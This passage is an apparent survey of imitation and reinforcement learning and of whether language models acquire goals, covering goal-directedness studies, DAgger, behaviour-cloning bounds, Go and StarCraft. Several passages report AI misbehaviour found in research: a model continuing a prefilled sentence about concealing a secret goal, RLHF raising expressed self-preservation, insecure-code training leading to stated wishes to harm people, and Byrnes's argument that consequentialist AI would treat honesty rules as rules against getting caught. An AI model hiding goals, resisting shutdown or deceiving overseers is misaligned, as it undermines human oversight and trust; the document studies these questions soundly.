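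*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) proved that these methods cannot in general prepare an agent for every goal. Each skill they find is the best policy for some reward that depends on the state. But in an environment with |S| states and |A| actions, they find at most |S| distinct skills, apart from certain special cases, and allowing more codes only produces duplicates. Up to |A|^|S| different policies could be best for some reward. With 10 states and 4 actions, the methods find at most 10 distinct skills, while as many as 1,048,576 policies could be best for some reward.

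The same paper has a more favourable result about using the skills as a starting point. If an opponent chose the hardest possible reward after practice, the best preparation would be to visit states in the same proportions as the skills do on average. "Best" here accounts for both the reward the agent misses and how much it has to change its behaviour. The proof assumes an idealised learner that can directly adjust how often it visits each state, without first having to discover which actions achieve this.

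Forward-backward representations avoid a fixed list of skills. The agent learns two functions, F and B, whose product F(s, a, z) · B(s′) estimates how often it will visit state s′ if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy with code z. Later visits count for less. Given a reward r, the agent averages r(s′)B(s′) over its recorded states to get a code z, and F(s, a, z) · z then estimates the return from each action. The agent can use these estimates to act without further training. Because the code has a fixed length, two rewards that differ only in ways that B does not capture will lead to the same behaviour.

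In self-supervised goal-reaching, the goal is a state. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz et al., 2025) uses two networks. Given a current state and action, one learns to distinguish states that came later in the same trajectory from states in other trajectories, so its score indicates how likely the action is to lead to a particular state. The other, the policy, receives a goal and learns to choose actions that score highly for it. The agents explored simulated environments from scratch, without demonstrations or external reward.

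Most earlier reinforcement learning research used networks of about 2 to 5 layers, but Wang and colleagues tried up to 1,024. Networks of up to 64 layers performed 2 to 5 times as well as 4-layer networks at moving objects with a robot arm, over 20 times as well in long mazes, and over 50 times as well with a simulated humanoid. Performance often jumped at a particular depth. With 4 layers the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the goal, with 16 it walked upright, and with 256 it learned to vault over a wall in a maze. The deeper version beat all the other goal-reaching methods in the comparison on 8 of 10 tasks.

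These agents succeeded in learning complex behaviour without a designer rewarding their actions. But they still received a goal as an input, and the researchers chose which features of a state counted as the goal. The paper even defines the objective as a reward equal to the probability density of reaching the goal at the next step. Some goals are also hard to express as a state to reach. For example, if a robot should clean the kitchen without waking anyone, its goal must also cover what happens while it cleans.

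### A model's own actions as evidence

A model that predicts an expert's actions can be used to act in the expert's place. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) points out that the model may then treat its own actions as evidence about the world. In the paper's simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other contains a frog. The training data come from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box, so the model correctly learns that opening a box is always followed by a prize. If the model has to choose and does not have information about where the prize is, it picks each box with probability 0.5. After it picks one, the correct probability of a prize is still 0.5, but the model predicts a prize with certainty because only an informed expert ever opened a box in its data.

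The error can persist even when the results contradict it. Ortega and colleagues consider a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10%. At first, an imitator gives each arm a 20% chance of being the best. Suppose it pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If it treats the pull as the expert's, the probability that arm 3 is the best becomes

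0.6 × 0.25 / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.33.

The imitator has become more confident in the arm after losing on it. If it uses only the result as evidence, not its own choice, the probability is 0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75), or 0.08. Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times for 20 pulls. Two of the three imitators that treated their own pulls as evidence settled on a wrong arm, while all three that did not were mostly pulling the best arm by the end.

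In causal inference terms, the agent's own action is an intervention, so it is evidence about what comes after it but not about the hidden facts that would have led an expert to take it. Outcome conditioning involves a similar mistake. If an operator enters a target of 10 in the gamble example, the model acts as if the gamble were certain to pay.

More recordings of the expert do not solve the problem, because they never show what the expert would do after the imitator's mistakes. Ortega and colleagues solve it by letting the model act during training while an expert indicates what they would have done at each point. The researchers describe learning this from recordings alone as an open problem. The error disappears if the model can observe everything relevant that the expert knew, as when the boxes are transparent, and it is small if the observations reveal most of it. A language model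 can make this error when its training text leaves out what the writer knew. It may generate a statement that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers and then use that statement as evidence about the menu.

### Training agents to predict what they will observe

A model can learn the consequences of its own actions if its training includes them. In 2026, several groups tested whether teaching language-model agents to predict their next observation makes them act better.

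*ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that type commands into a computer terminal. The baseline is GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task and makes the more successful ones more likely. The reward is 1 if the final tests pass and 0 otherwise. ECHO adds a second loss, which trains the model to predict the terminal's response to each command, so the agent can learn even from failed attempts.

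The researchers gave both versions the same number of training steps and tested them on TerminalBench-2.0, a set of 89 difficult terminal tasks, with five attempts at each. Adding prediction raised the success rate from 2.70% to 5.17% (12 to 23 of 445 attempts) for a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 5.17% to 10.79% (23 to 48) for one with 14 billion. A third model, which had already learned from about 15,000 expert demonstrations, improved only from 7.64% to 7.87%. The weight on prediction also had to be small. At four times the chosen weight, training could collapse, with the model issuing commands whose output was easy to predict but useless, which resembles the dark-room problem.

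In a further test, Shrivastava and colleagues continued training an already trained 8-billion-parameter agent on prediction alone, with the reward switched off. At the best point in this extra training, the agent's success rate was 3.8 percentage points higher on new tasks of a familiar kind and 10.0 points higher on writing Python scripts. On another set of tasks it fell by 3.9 points. So prediction can sometimes improve behaviour without a reward, but this agent had already learned from rewards to pursue the tasks in its instructions.

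The choice of what a model learns to predict may matter more than whether it predicts at all. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (Cai, Yang et al., 2026) compares ordinary next-observation training with a method in which the agent first writes a tentative description of its environment and lists the information it still needs. A search through past experience then collects relevant evidence, which a larger model turns into a text for the agent to learn. The table shows the success rates of a model with 1.5 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, averaged over three runs.

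| Initial training | After a little imitation | After imitation and RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 74.0% |
| Predicting the next observation | 3.1% | 76.8% |
| Answering the agent's own questions | 24.7% | 83.1% |

Training the agent to predict observations made it worse before reinforcement learning and gave it only a small advantage afterward, less than the variation between runs. Training it to answer its own questions helped both before and after reinforcement learning. Part of this benefit may have come from a larger model, which wrote training text for the question-answering method on ALFWorld but not for the next-observation method.

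None of these comparisons shows that the benefit comes from accurate prediction. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, rewarding it for how closely its prediction resembled the next observation. In the mismatched control, the target was a real observation from a different moment, so the model did the same kind of exercise but learned false information about what its actions do. In another version, a coin flip determined the reward. The results below are for ALFWorld when the prompt lists the available actions.

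| Training | Prediction accuracy | Success on one attempt | Solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Random reward | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training on mismatched observations made the model much worse at prediction but still produced 89% of the improvement on single attempts. Training on random rewards produced 73%. Without the list of actions, the model trained on true observations did worse than both controls, succeeding on 9.0% of single attempts against 14.5% with mismatched observations and 14.3% with random rewards. Che and colleagues found that all three kinds of training made the agent less repetitive and more likely to produce valid actions. With the list, the share of steps on which the agent repeated itself fell from 25% to 2–3%.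 Much of the gain may therefore have come from better habits in using the interface rather than a better understanding of the world.

This result applies most directly to methods that reward prediction alone. ECHO adds prediction to a reward for completing the task. Its baseline had the same amount of reinforcement learning, so extra training steps cannot explain ECHO's advantage. But Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ECHO with mismatched terminal output, a test that would show how much of the improvement depends on the predictions being right.

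## Whether models trained to predict people acquire goals

In the methods described so far, a designer adds the goal or the agent finds one through exploration. A model trained on human writing might instead pick up goals from its data. People usually write to achieve something, so inferring what a writer wants helps a model predict the next word.

### How a predictor can learn goals from text

The lever log shows why training would favour this. A predictor given only the fact that people pulled lever A 70% of the time cannot get its average loss below 0.61. Suppose each entry in the log begins with a remark, and everyone who complains of the cold pulls A while everyone who complains of the heat pulls B. A predictor that uses the remark can reduce its loss to zero. If a new entry begins with a complaint about the heat, it will output B. The prompt now determines which outcome the predictor's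 output serves, even though nobody gave it a utility function.

Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model can predict a document better by inferring its writer's beliefs and aims. Writers have beliefs about the world and desires about how it should be, and these lead them to form an intention to communicate something. The training data contain only the resulting text, but a single document usually comes from a writer whose beliefs and aims are fairly consistent, so a model can infer them from the opening and use them to predict the rest.

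Andreas tested part of this idea by training a small neural network on 10,000 artificial documents, each a list of ten statements. A third of the imaginary authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and a third believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. The documents were not labeled by author, but a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for one type of author, it produced statements consistent with that type 89% of the time. These authors had beliefs but no goals, so the experiment shows only that prediction can lead a network to represent a hidden author.

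Andreas also describes two experiments that bear more directly on goals. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and matched the reviewers' ratings 92% of the time although the network was not trained on ratings. Fixing that neuron at a high or low value made the network write praise or complaints. Lin, Hilton and Evans later asked language models questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of the answers were truthful. The share rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. The prompts gave no information about the questions, so they must have changed which kind of writer the model imitated.

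None of these models had been through RL, so prediction alone can teach a model to infer something about a writer's aims and to write accordingly. Whether this amounts to goal-directed behaviour depends on how the model responds when its actions have different consequences. If someone swaps the wiring of the two levers, a predictor that has only linked complaints about heat with lever B will keep choosing B and make the room hotter. A predictor whose data included people noticing such changes and adapting might switch levers.

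### Whose goal it is

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot built on a base model as playing a role. The prompt describes a helpful assistant, and the model continues the text as such an assistant would. The paper also describes the model as a simulator that can produce many characters. A character may appear to have goals, but the paper argues that the simulator has none. Sutton also denies that language models have goals.

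In the game of twenty questions, a person chooses an object at the start, but a chatbot may not. The chatbot's answers are consistent with one another, and when the player gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the player has it regenerate that last response, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which could not happen if it had settled on one at the start. The same method can be used to find out whether a model has settled on a goal.

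A goal can belong to a character the model is playing, persist across prompts, or result from a particular stage of training, and each possibility calls for a different test. If the goal belongs to a character, it should disappear or reverse when the prompt sets up a different character. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe writing the first sentence of reasoning for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The sentence was about being careful not to reveal a secret goal, and they left the model to fill in the goal. The model filled in making paperclips, a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. They consider it extremely implausible that anything in the later stages of training encouraged this goal, and think the model drew on stories about AI.

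To find a goal that persists across prompts, researchers would have to give a model many unrelated roles, some with opposite aims, and look for an outcome its behaviour favours in every role. Even then they would not know where the goal came from. A base model might, for example, learn a general tendency towards self-preservation from its data, because most human writers want to stay alive.

To show that a stage of training instilled a goal, researchers would have to compare a model's responses to the same prompts before and after that stage. Shanahan and colleagues cite an experiment by Perez and colleagues, who found that some forms of RL from human feedback made models more likely to express a desire for self-preservation. This is evidence that the training changed what the models say, but researchers would have to test the models' actions to show that they pursue survival.

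A goal can also fit more than one of these descriptions. Marks and colleagues argue that the stages after pre-training refine one character, the Assistant, who then appears in nearly every conversation. In experiments they cite, a model trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests began to express a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. This did not happen when the training prompts asked for insecure code. They think this is because sabotaging someone's code is evidence of a malicious character, whereas writing insecure code on request is not. If they are right, training can instil a goal that persists across conversations but still belongs to a character.

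Marks and colleagues leave open whether a model has any agency beyond that of the Assistant, the character it plays. On one view, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. On another, it is like a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. It would be evidence for the second view if the same goal kept influencing the text even when the model was writing a recipe or an unrelated character's lines.

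### Measurements of goal-directedness

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities to achieve a goal stated in the prompt. Their score is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is the model's average return, R₀ is the return from random choices, and R* is the return the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. They estimated R* by testing each ability separately and simulating the combined result. For example, if random choices produce a tower of 15 cm on average, full use of the model's abilities would produce 18 cm, and the model manages 17 cm, its score is two thirds. A weak model that does its best can therefore score higher than a strong one that cuts corners.

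In one task, the models were given three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. They could measure a block as often as they liked, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. A model that measured a 10 cm block and a 9 cm block once each would get their order wrong about 23% of the time. With nine measurements of each, this would fall to about 1%.

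Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but continued without taking them. No model was clearly fully goal-directed on the tasks that involved measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance only somewhat. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the goal-directedness score reflects a fairly stable property of each model.

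All eight were released chat models that had already been trained with RL, so the results do not show how much of their effort came from training on prediction. RL may also explain some of the shortfall. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, which would conflict with careful measuring. The tests also covered only goals stated in the prompt, so they cannot show whether a model has a goal that persists without a prompt.

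*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment much like swapping the levers. In it, gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with openly available weights, had to move through a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In a grid with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. Its behaviour therefore depended largely on whether it needed the key, but partly on a general tendency to move towards keys.

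*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,194 decisions by the same model in a similar grid. The researchers trained small classifiers on the model's internal activations to estimate its beliefs about where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They also inferred from its choices how much it valued each situation. The belief-action gap is the expected value the model loses by taking its chosen action instead of the best one, given those beliefs and values. If a model believes there is an 80% chance that the key is on its left and a 20% chance that it is on its right, and reaching the key is worth 1, going right has a gap of 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6.

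The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers made the model answer at once and 0.268 when it reasoned in writing first. This improvement did not come with a clearer picture of the grid, because the classifiers could identify the model's exact position 35% of the time before reasoning and only 13% afterwards. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and moved that way anyway. The gap is a rough measure, however, because the inferred values predicted 29% of the model's actions before reasoning and 45% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among the four possible moves.

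Both grid studies tested a model that OpenAI had trained with RL to reason before answering. Making it answer without reasoning does not turn it back into a base model, so the difference between the two gaps cannot show what RL added to prediction.

Unlike the researchers in those studies, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let players choose their own goals in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*. They had 175 people and five models play a game about brewing potions, running each model 50 times. On each of 144 turns, the player picked one of six potions and tried to guess its recipe, which had two or four ingredients in a set order. Afterwards, the players took a test on all the recipes. Nobody had told them about it or offered them a reward for learning the recipes.

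People tended to work out several recipes and practise them in turn. They picked the right ingredients on 40% of turns during the game and 64% in the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during the game but worse in the test, because they found a recipe that worked and kept repeating it. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to people in how it chose potions, and its test scores were nearly perfect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout. Runs of the same model also differed less from each other than people did, and telling GPT-5 and Gemini to act as human participants made little difference.

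These four models had also been through RL, so repeating a known recipe could be a habit from training that rewarded success, but there is no way to tell without tests of their base models. The fifth model, Centaur, is closer to pure imitation, because its developers trained it on people's choices in psychology experiments. It too failed to match people, learning less than they did and switching potions more often. But it often needed several prompts to give a valid answer, so its results may reflect general weakness at the game.

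None of the four studies tested a base model. Giving the key task to a model before and after RL would be more informative, although a base model might fail only because it does not follow instructions reliably. Everitt and colleagues' method could help because it scores a model relative to its own abilities.

### A predictor without goals as a safety measure

Some researchers want to build systems without goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but not act. One part would produce theories to explain observations, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would track uncertainty to keep the system from becoming overconfident in a single theory. Scientists could use it for research, and developers could use it as a guardrail that estimates whether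 an AI agent's proposed action would cause harm. Bengio and colleagues treat the gap identified in premise 1 as an advantage, since a system with no principle for choosing actions should have no reason to deceive people or seek power.

One objection is that such a system becomes an agent as soon as something acts on its answers, just as the lever predictor does once someone adds a ranking of outcomes. Shanahan and colleagues make a similar point about role play. If a chatbot can send email or use a bank account, its actions have real effects even when it is only playing a part, and someone can lose money as a result.

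This objection shows that a predictor is easy to turn into an agent, but not that it would pursue anything by itself. If a separate program supplies the ranking, people can inspect the goal in that program, though someone still has to prevent others from attaching a worse one. A predictor used as a guardrail has another problem, because its forecasts help decide which actions are taken and so can change what they predict, as a published traffic forecast affects the traffic.

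Another objection is that a system has to represent agents to predict them. Andreas's examples suggest that even simple predictors learn something about the aims of the people they predict. If someone asks a Scientist AI what a skilled fraudster would write to obtain a password, an accurate answer is a working plan for fraud. Representing a goal is different from pursuing it, and a novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone. Bengio and colleagues also intend the Scientist AI to explain what it observes, not to imitate people, so it should be less likely than a chatbot to adopt a role. But this reply assumes that the goals the system represents never influence its other answers. Existing measurements cannot show whether that is true, because the models tested had all been trained to act as assistants or to imitate people's choices.

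### Imitation and the pursuit of consequences

The safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that imitation is fairly safe but cannot produce artificial superintelligence (ASI). Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, argues that in practice an AI can achieve something difficult in only two ways. One is consequentialism, in which the AI has desires about the future and searches for actions that will fulfil them, as in RL and planning. The other is imitative learning, in which the AI predicts what a skilled person would do and then does it. A language model can turn a prediction into an action by outputting the token it predicts. In Byrnes's view, people cannot learn this way, because predicting someone's speech involves sounds while speaking involves commands to the muscles.

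Byrnes expects consequentialist systems to be ruthless by default because they look for any action that achieves the objective. Such a system would treat a rule against lying, for example, as a rule against getting caught. An imitator copies people who are mostly not ruthless, so it picks up their restraint along with their skills. He believes that language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation in pre-training, and that this is why they are not ruthless.

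He does not expect this to last. To explain why, he imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humanity invented writing, science and industry without outside training data, and he asks whether the models could make similar progress. They would need a way to select new ideas, and he argues that errors would build up unless the selection depended on results. Over the centuries, the influence of human text would fade and the pursuit of results would take over. He therefore thinks language models will either remain imitators and never reach superintelligence, or become consequentialists and lose their restraint.

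A commenter on the essay replied that RL makes up a growing share of language-model training, so older papers that play down its effect may no longer apply. The commenter also argued that a good enough imitator would copy how people invent things, including the social instincts that restrain them. Byrnes answered that a model can imitate a person before or after a month of studying mathematics, but not the learning in between, at least not well enough to develop a new field.

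Imitation and consequentialism differ less sharply if the people being imitated are pursuing consequences. A model that copies them well enough to change levers after someone swaps the wiring is behaving like a consequentialist, even though it learned this by imitation. How restrained the model is also depends on whom it imitates. Human text includes swindlers and stories about murderous machines, and Shanahan and colleagues warn that a model can play those roles too.

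## What imitation of human data can and cannot guarantee

Byrnes's view that imitators will never reach superintelligence and the third premise of the 2021 argument both depend on the assumption that imitation has a limit. Under idealised assumptions, this limit is the demonstrators' average performance, which a perfect imitator matches exactly but real imitators often fall short of.

### Deriving the imitation ceiling

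Suppose that demonstrators in situation s take action a with probability p(a | s), and that a model gives the same action the probability q(a | s). Imitation learning usually minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln q(a | s) over the recorded actions. With unlimited data, the cross-entropy in one situation is

−Σ p(a | s) ln q(a | s) = H(p) + KL(p, q),

where the sum runs over actions. H(p) is the entropy of the demonstrators' own choices, which training cannot change. KL(p, q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when q equals p. The loss is therefore lowest when the model copies the demonstrators' probabilities, as the lever predictor did when it settled on 0.7.

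The probability of a whole episode is the product of the probabilities of the starting situation, each action in its situation, and each new situation given the action before it. If the imitator acts in the same environment as its demonstrators, only the action probabilities can differ, and a perfect imitator matches those. It therefore produces every episode as often as the demonstrators do, so its average return is the same as theirs. In the lever room, the imitator and the people in the log both warmed the room 69% of the time.

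When the data come from several people, a perfect imitator's average score is the average of theirs, weighted by how much data each supplied. If three cleaners contribute equally and score 4, 6 and 11, the imitator averages 7. In this idealised case, the imitator does worse than the best cleaner. This limit is stricter than the usual imitation ceiling, which is that a model cannot beat the humans in its data. A prompt can raise the average by changing whom the model imitates. If the prompt indicates that the third cleaner is at work, the imitator should average 11, but no prompt can raise its average above that.

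The derivation depends on several assumptions:

- The data cover every situation the imitator will meet, and the model can represent the demonstrators' behaviour.
- The imitator sees everything relevant that the demonstrators saw. The expert who knew which box held the prize broke this assumption.
- The imitator samples actions at the probabilities it has learned. If it always took the most probable action, it would pull lever A every time and warm the room 90% of the time. This is one way to achieve transcendence, in which a model outperforms every demonstrator it was trained to imitate.
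- The imitator acts in the same environment, with the same body.
- The same goal defines the return for both.

The last assumption can be relaxed. Since the imitator reproduces the demonstrators' episodes, it matches their average score on any measure, including ones they never thought about. If someone scores the three cleaners on how quietly they work, the imitator will be exactly as quiet as they were on average. This makes the second premise of the 2021 argument more precise: on a goal that no human pursues, the imitator still earns whatever human behaviour happens to earn, but nothing in its training pushes the score up.

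Specialists mostly accept the limit. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, write that an imitator is not generally intended to outperform its expert, though they list exceptions that correct for poor demonstrations. They also describe inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward an expert seems to be pursuing and then trains an agent to maximise it. This agent can do better than the expert because it copies the expert's goal rather than the expert's actions.

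### How small errors compound

No real imitator is perfect, and an error can affect later steps. Suppose a robot that learned to clean kitchens from recordings of a human cleaner knocks over the bin. The cleaner never did this, so the recordings contain no example of what to do with rubbish all over the floor, and the robot is more likely to make another mistake.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell that bounds the harm from an imitator's mistakes. Suppose an episode has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the imitator chooses a different action from the expert's in a fraction ε of the situations the expert visits. The imitator's total penalty can then exceed the expert's by as much as εT². With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, that is 100, the maximum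 penalty for a whole episode. If each mistake added a penalty of 1 and had no further effect, the excess would be εT, or 1.

The loss reaches 100 only if the errors fall in the worst possible place. An imitator that always gets the first step wrong but would match the expert on the other 99 has an error rate of 1%, yet if nothing can undo that first step, it incurs the full loss on all 100. If the errors are spread evenly over the episode and the first one still can't be undone, the expected loss is about 37. Ross and colleagues also cite Kääriäinen's example of a program that predicts a sequence from its own previous outputs, where a second error can cancel the first. With the same ε and T, that program makes about 29 mistakes.

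### Asking the demonstrator again

More recordings of the expert may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller to steer from the screen image in the racing game Super Tux Kart, using laps driven by a human on a track that floats in space. The controller kept falling off the track, and training it on more laps made no difference, because the human's laps were much alike and rarely showed how to recover from a bad position.

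Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), gets the missing examples by letting the imitator drive:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let that policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new policy on everything so far, and repeat.

After 15 rounds of about one lap each, the DAgger controller never fell off the track. An earlier method that also collected new data from the expert fell about twice a lap even after 20 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, the ordinary imitator often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from a distance, so its recordings did not show how to get over an obstacle from right beside it. DAgger's imitator also got stuck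 in its early rounds, which added the expert's actions for those situations to its training data.

Ross and colleagues proved that DAgger's extra cost grows as uTε plus a constant, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows linearly with T. If a mistake is fatal, u can be as large as T, and the growth is quadratic again. The guarantee is relative to the expert's performance, so DAgger helps an imitator match the expert but not surpass it. DAgger also needs an expert who is available throughout training, and the writers of most internet text are not available.

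A third experiment, closer to language modelling, used a program that read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its guess at the previous letter to help with the next. The program read 83.6% of letters correctly when it was trained with the previous letter always correct, and 85.5% when it was trained with DAgger. The gain was small, probably because the image of each letter already contained most of the information needed to identify it, so a wrong guess did little harm to the next one. A language model writing a long answer depends much more on its own earlier output.

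### The 2024 revision

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that imitation from recordings is often not fundamentally worse than imitation with an expert on call. For over a decade, researchers had taken the quadratic bound to mean that it was. The paper studied behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss, the cross-entropy loss that language models use.

Their analysis replaces the error rate per step with ρ, the probability that the imitator and the expert choose differently at least once in an episode. If the total reward lies between 0 and R, the imitator can lose at most Rρ. If the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, ρ is the same whether the expert or the imitator is in control, because the two stay in identical situations until they first disagree. We can therefore estimate ρ from the expert's recordings, and the bound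 needs no further allowance for compounding errors. With R = 100 and ρ = 0.01, the loss is at most 1. This is consistent with the older bound, since an error rate of 1% per step over 100 steps allows ρ to be as high as 100%.

Foster and colleagues then proved that, with n demonstrations, the loss is at most 8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/n. Here |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among, which must include the expert's, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With a million candidate policies, R = 100 and δ = 0.05, about 14,000 demonstrations bring the guaranteed loss down to 1. Episode length affects the bound only if it increases R or the number of policies. The table shows how the number of demonstrations needed grows with episode length.

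| Expert and learner | Total reward has a fixed range | Reward at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable expert, one set of parameters for all steps | No growth | Linear |
| Predictable expert, separate parameters for each step | Linear | Quadratic |
| Expert who varies at random, one set of parameters | No growth | Quadratic in the worst case |

The bottom row is the closest to the case of language models, because they use the same parameters at every step and people do not always write the same thing in the same situation. Learning is also slower in this case, since halving the loss can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. Foster and colleagues found that, in the worst case, asking the expert for more advice during training does not make learning faster.

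In tests of the theory, networks were trained to imitate other networks. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the imitator's loss stayed about the same as the episodes got longer. In a task that required closing brackets in the right order, the loss rose with length. The proposed explanation is that longer sequences need a more complex policy.

The guarantee is weaker when the learner cannot represent the expert's policy. If even the best policy it can represent disagrees with the expert at some rate per step, the resulting loss can again grow with the length of the episode. This may explain why the kart kept falling off the track, since its steering was a weighted sum of the colours in a 25-by-19-pixel image, and a human's steering is unlikely to be that simple.

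Foster and colleagues also constructed cases where it helps greatly if the learner can consult the expert during training. In one, the expert's first move is a complicated random choice, and the second move can correct any first move. A learner with only recordings has to copy the complicated choice, which can take arbitrarily many demonstrations. If it can consult the expert, it can make a poor first move and learn the easy correction. They admit the example is somewhat contrived.

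An expert who sometimes strays can provide similar help without being available during training. A cleaner who sometimes knocks over the bin, for example, provides data on states that a more careful cleaner would not reach. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) proves that a lower bound on the data needed for offline imitation no longer applies when the expert explores enough, meaning that no policy the algorithm might output visits any state more than C times as often as the expert does, for some fixed number C.

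### Go

Go allows a direct comparison between learning from people and learning from reward. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started from random moves and learned by playing against itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a second network of the same design to predict human moves, using amateur games from the online server KGS. They then tested how often each network's top-ranked move matched the one a professional played.

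| Network | Matches with professional moves |
|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% |
| Self-taught for 3 days | 49.0% |
| Larger network, self-taught for 40 days | 51.3% |

The human-trained network predicted human moves better and was at first the stronger player, but the self-taught network overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours. The self-taught network also better predicted who would win the professionals' games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. A network can therefore be worse at predicting an expert's moves but better at judging who will win.

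After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. In *AlphaGo Zero*, an article on DeepMind's website, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attributed the result to the program being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

Part of the gap between AlphaGo Zero and the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol comes from the earlier version's older network design, and that version had learned from self-play as well as from human games. AlphaGo Master is a better comparison. It used the same network design and the same kind of reinforcement learning as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and had some hand-written features. Master won 60 out of 60 online games against top professionals, so human data did not hold it to a human level once it had trained on reward. It lost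 to the larger version of AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11, and the human games or the hand-written features may have weakened it somewhat.

The human-trained player in the first comparison was not a pure imitator either, because the players in that test chose their moves with a tree search, which uses the network to look ahead through possible continuations. Search raised the final AlphaGo Zero's rating from 3,055 to 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The comparison therefore shows that reward produced a better network for a search to use, but it doesn't measure how far a policy that only imitates falls short.

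### StarCraft

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, is a better test of pure imitation, because it had no tree search and its imitation-only version played ranked games against people. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained it on 971,000 recorded games by players rated above 3,500, the top 22%. They then trained it further on 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200. Finally, they had it play for 44 days in a league of its own copies, with a reward for winning. The table gives its ratings for each of the game's three races, which play differently.

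| Race | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 |
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 |

Imitation alone put the program above 84% of ranked players, and reinforcement learning put it above 99.8%. But the skill of the players it imitated does not explain why imitation alone did no better. Its last training examples came from players rated above 6,200, and a perfect copy of those players would have played at about that level. The imitator's average rating was 3,699. By Vinyals and colleagues' rating formula, a player with that rating would beat one rated 6,200 in fewer than one game in 100,000.

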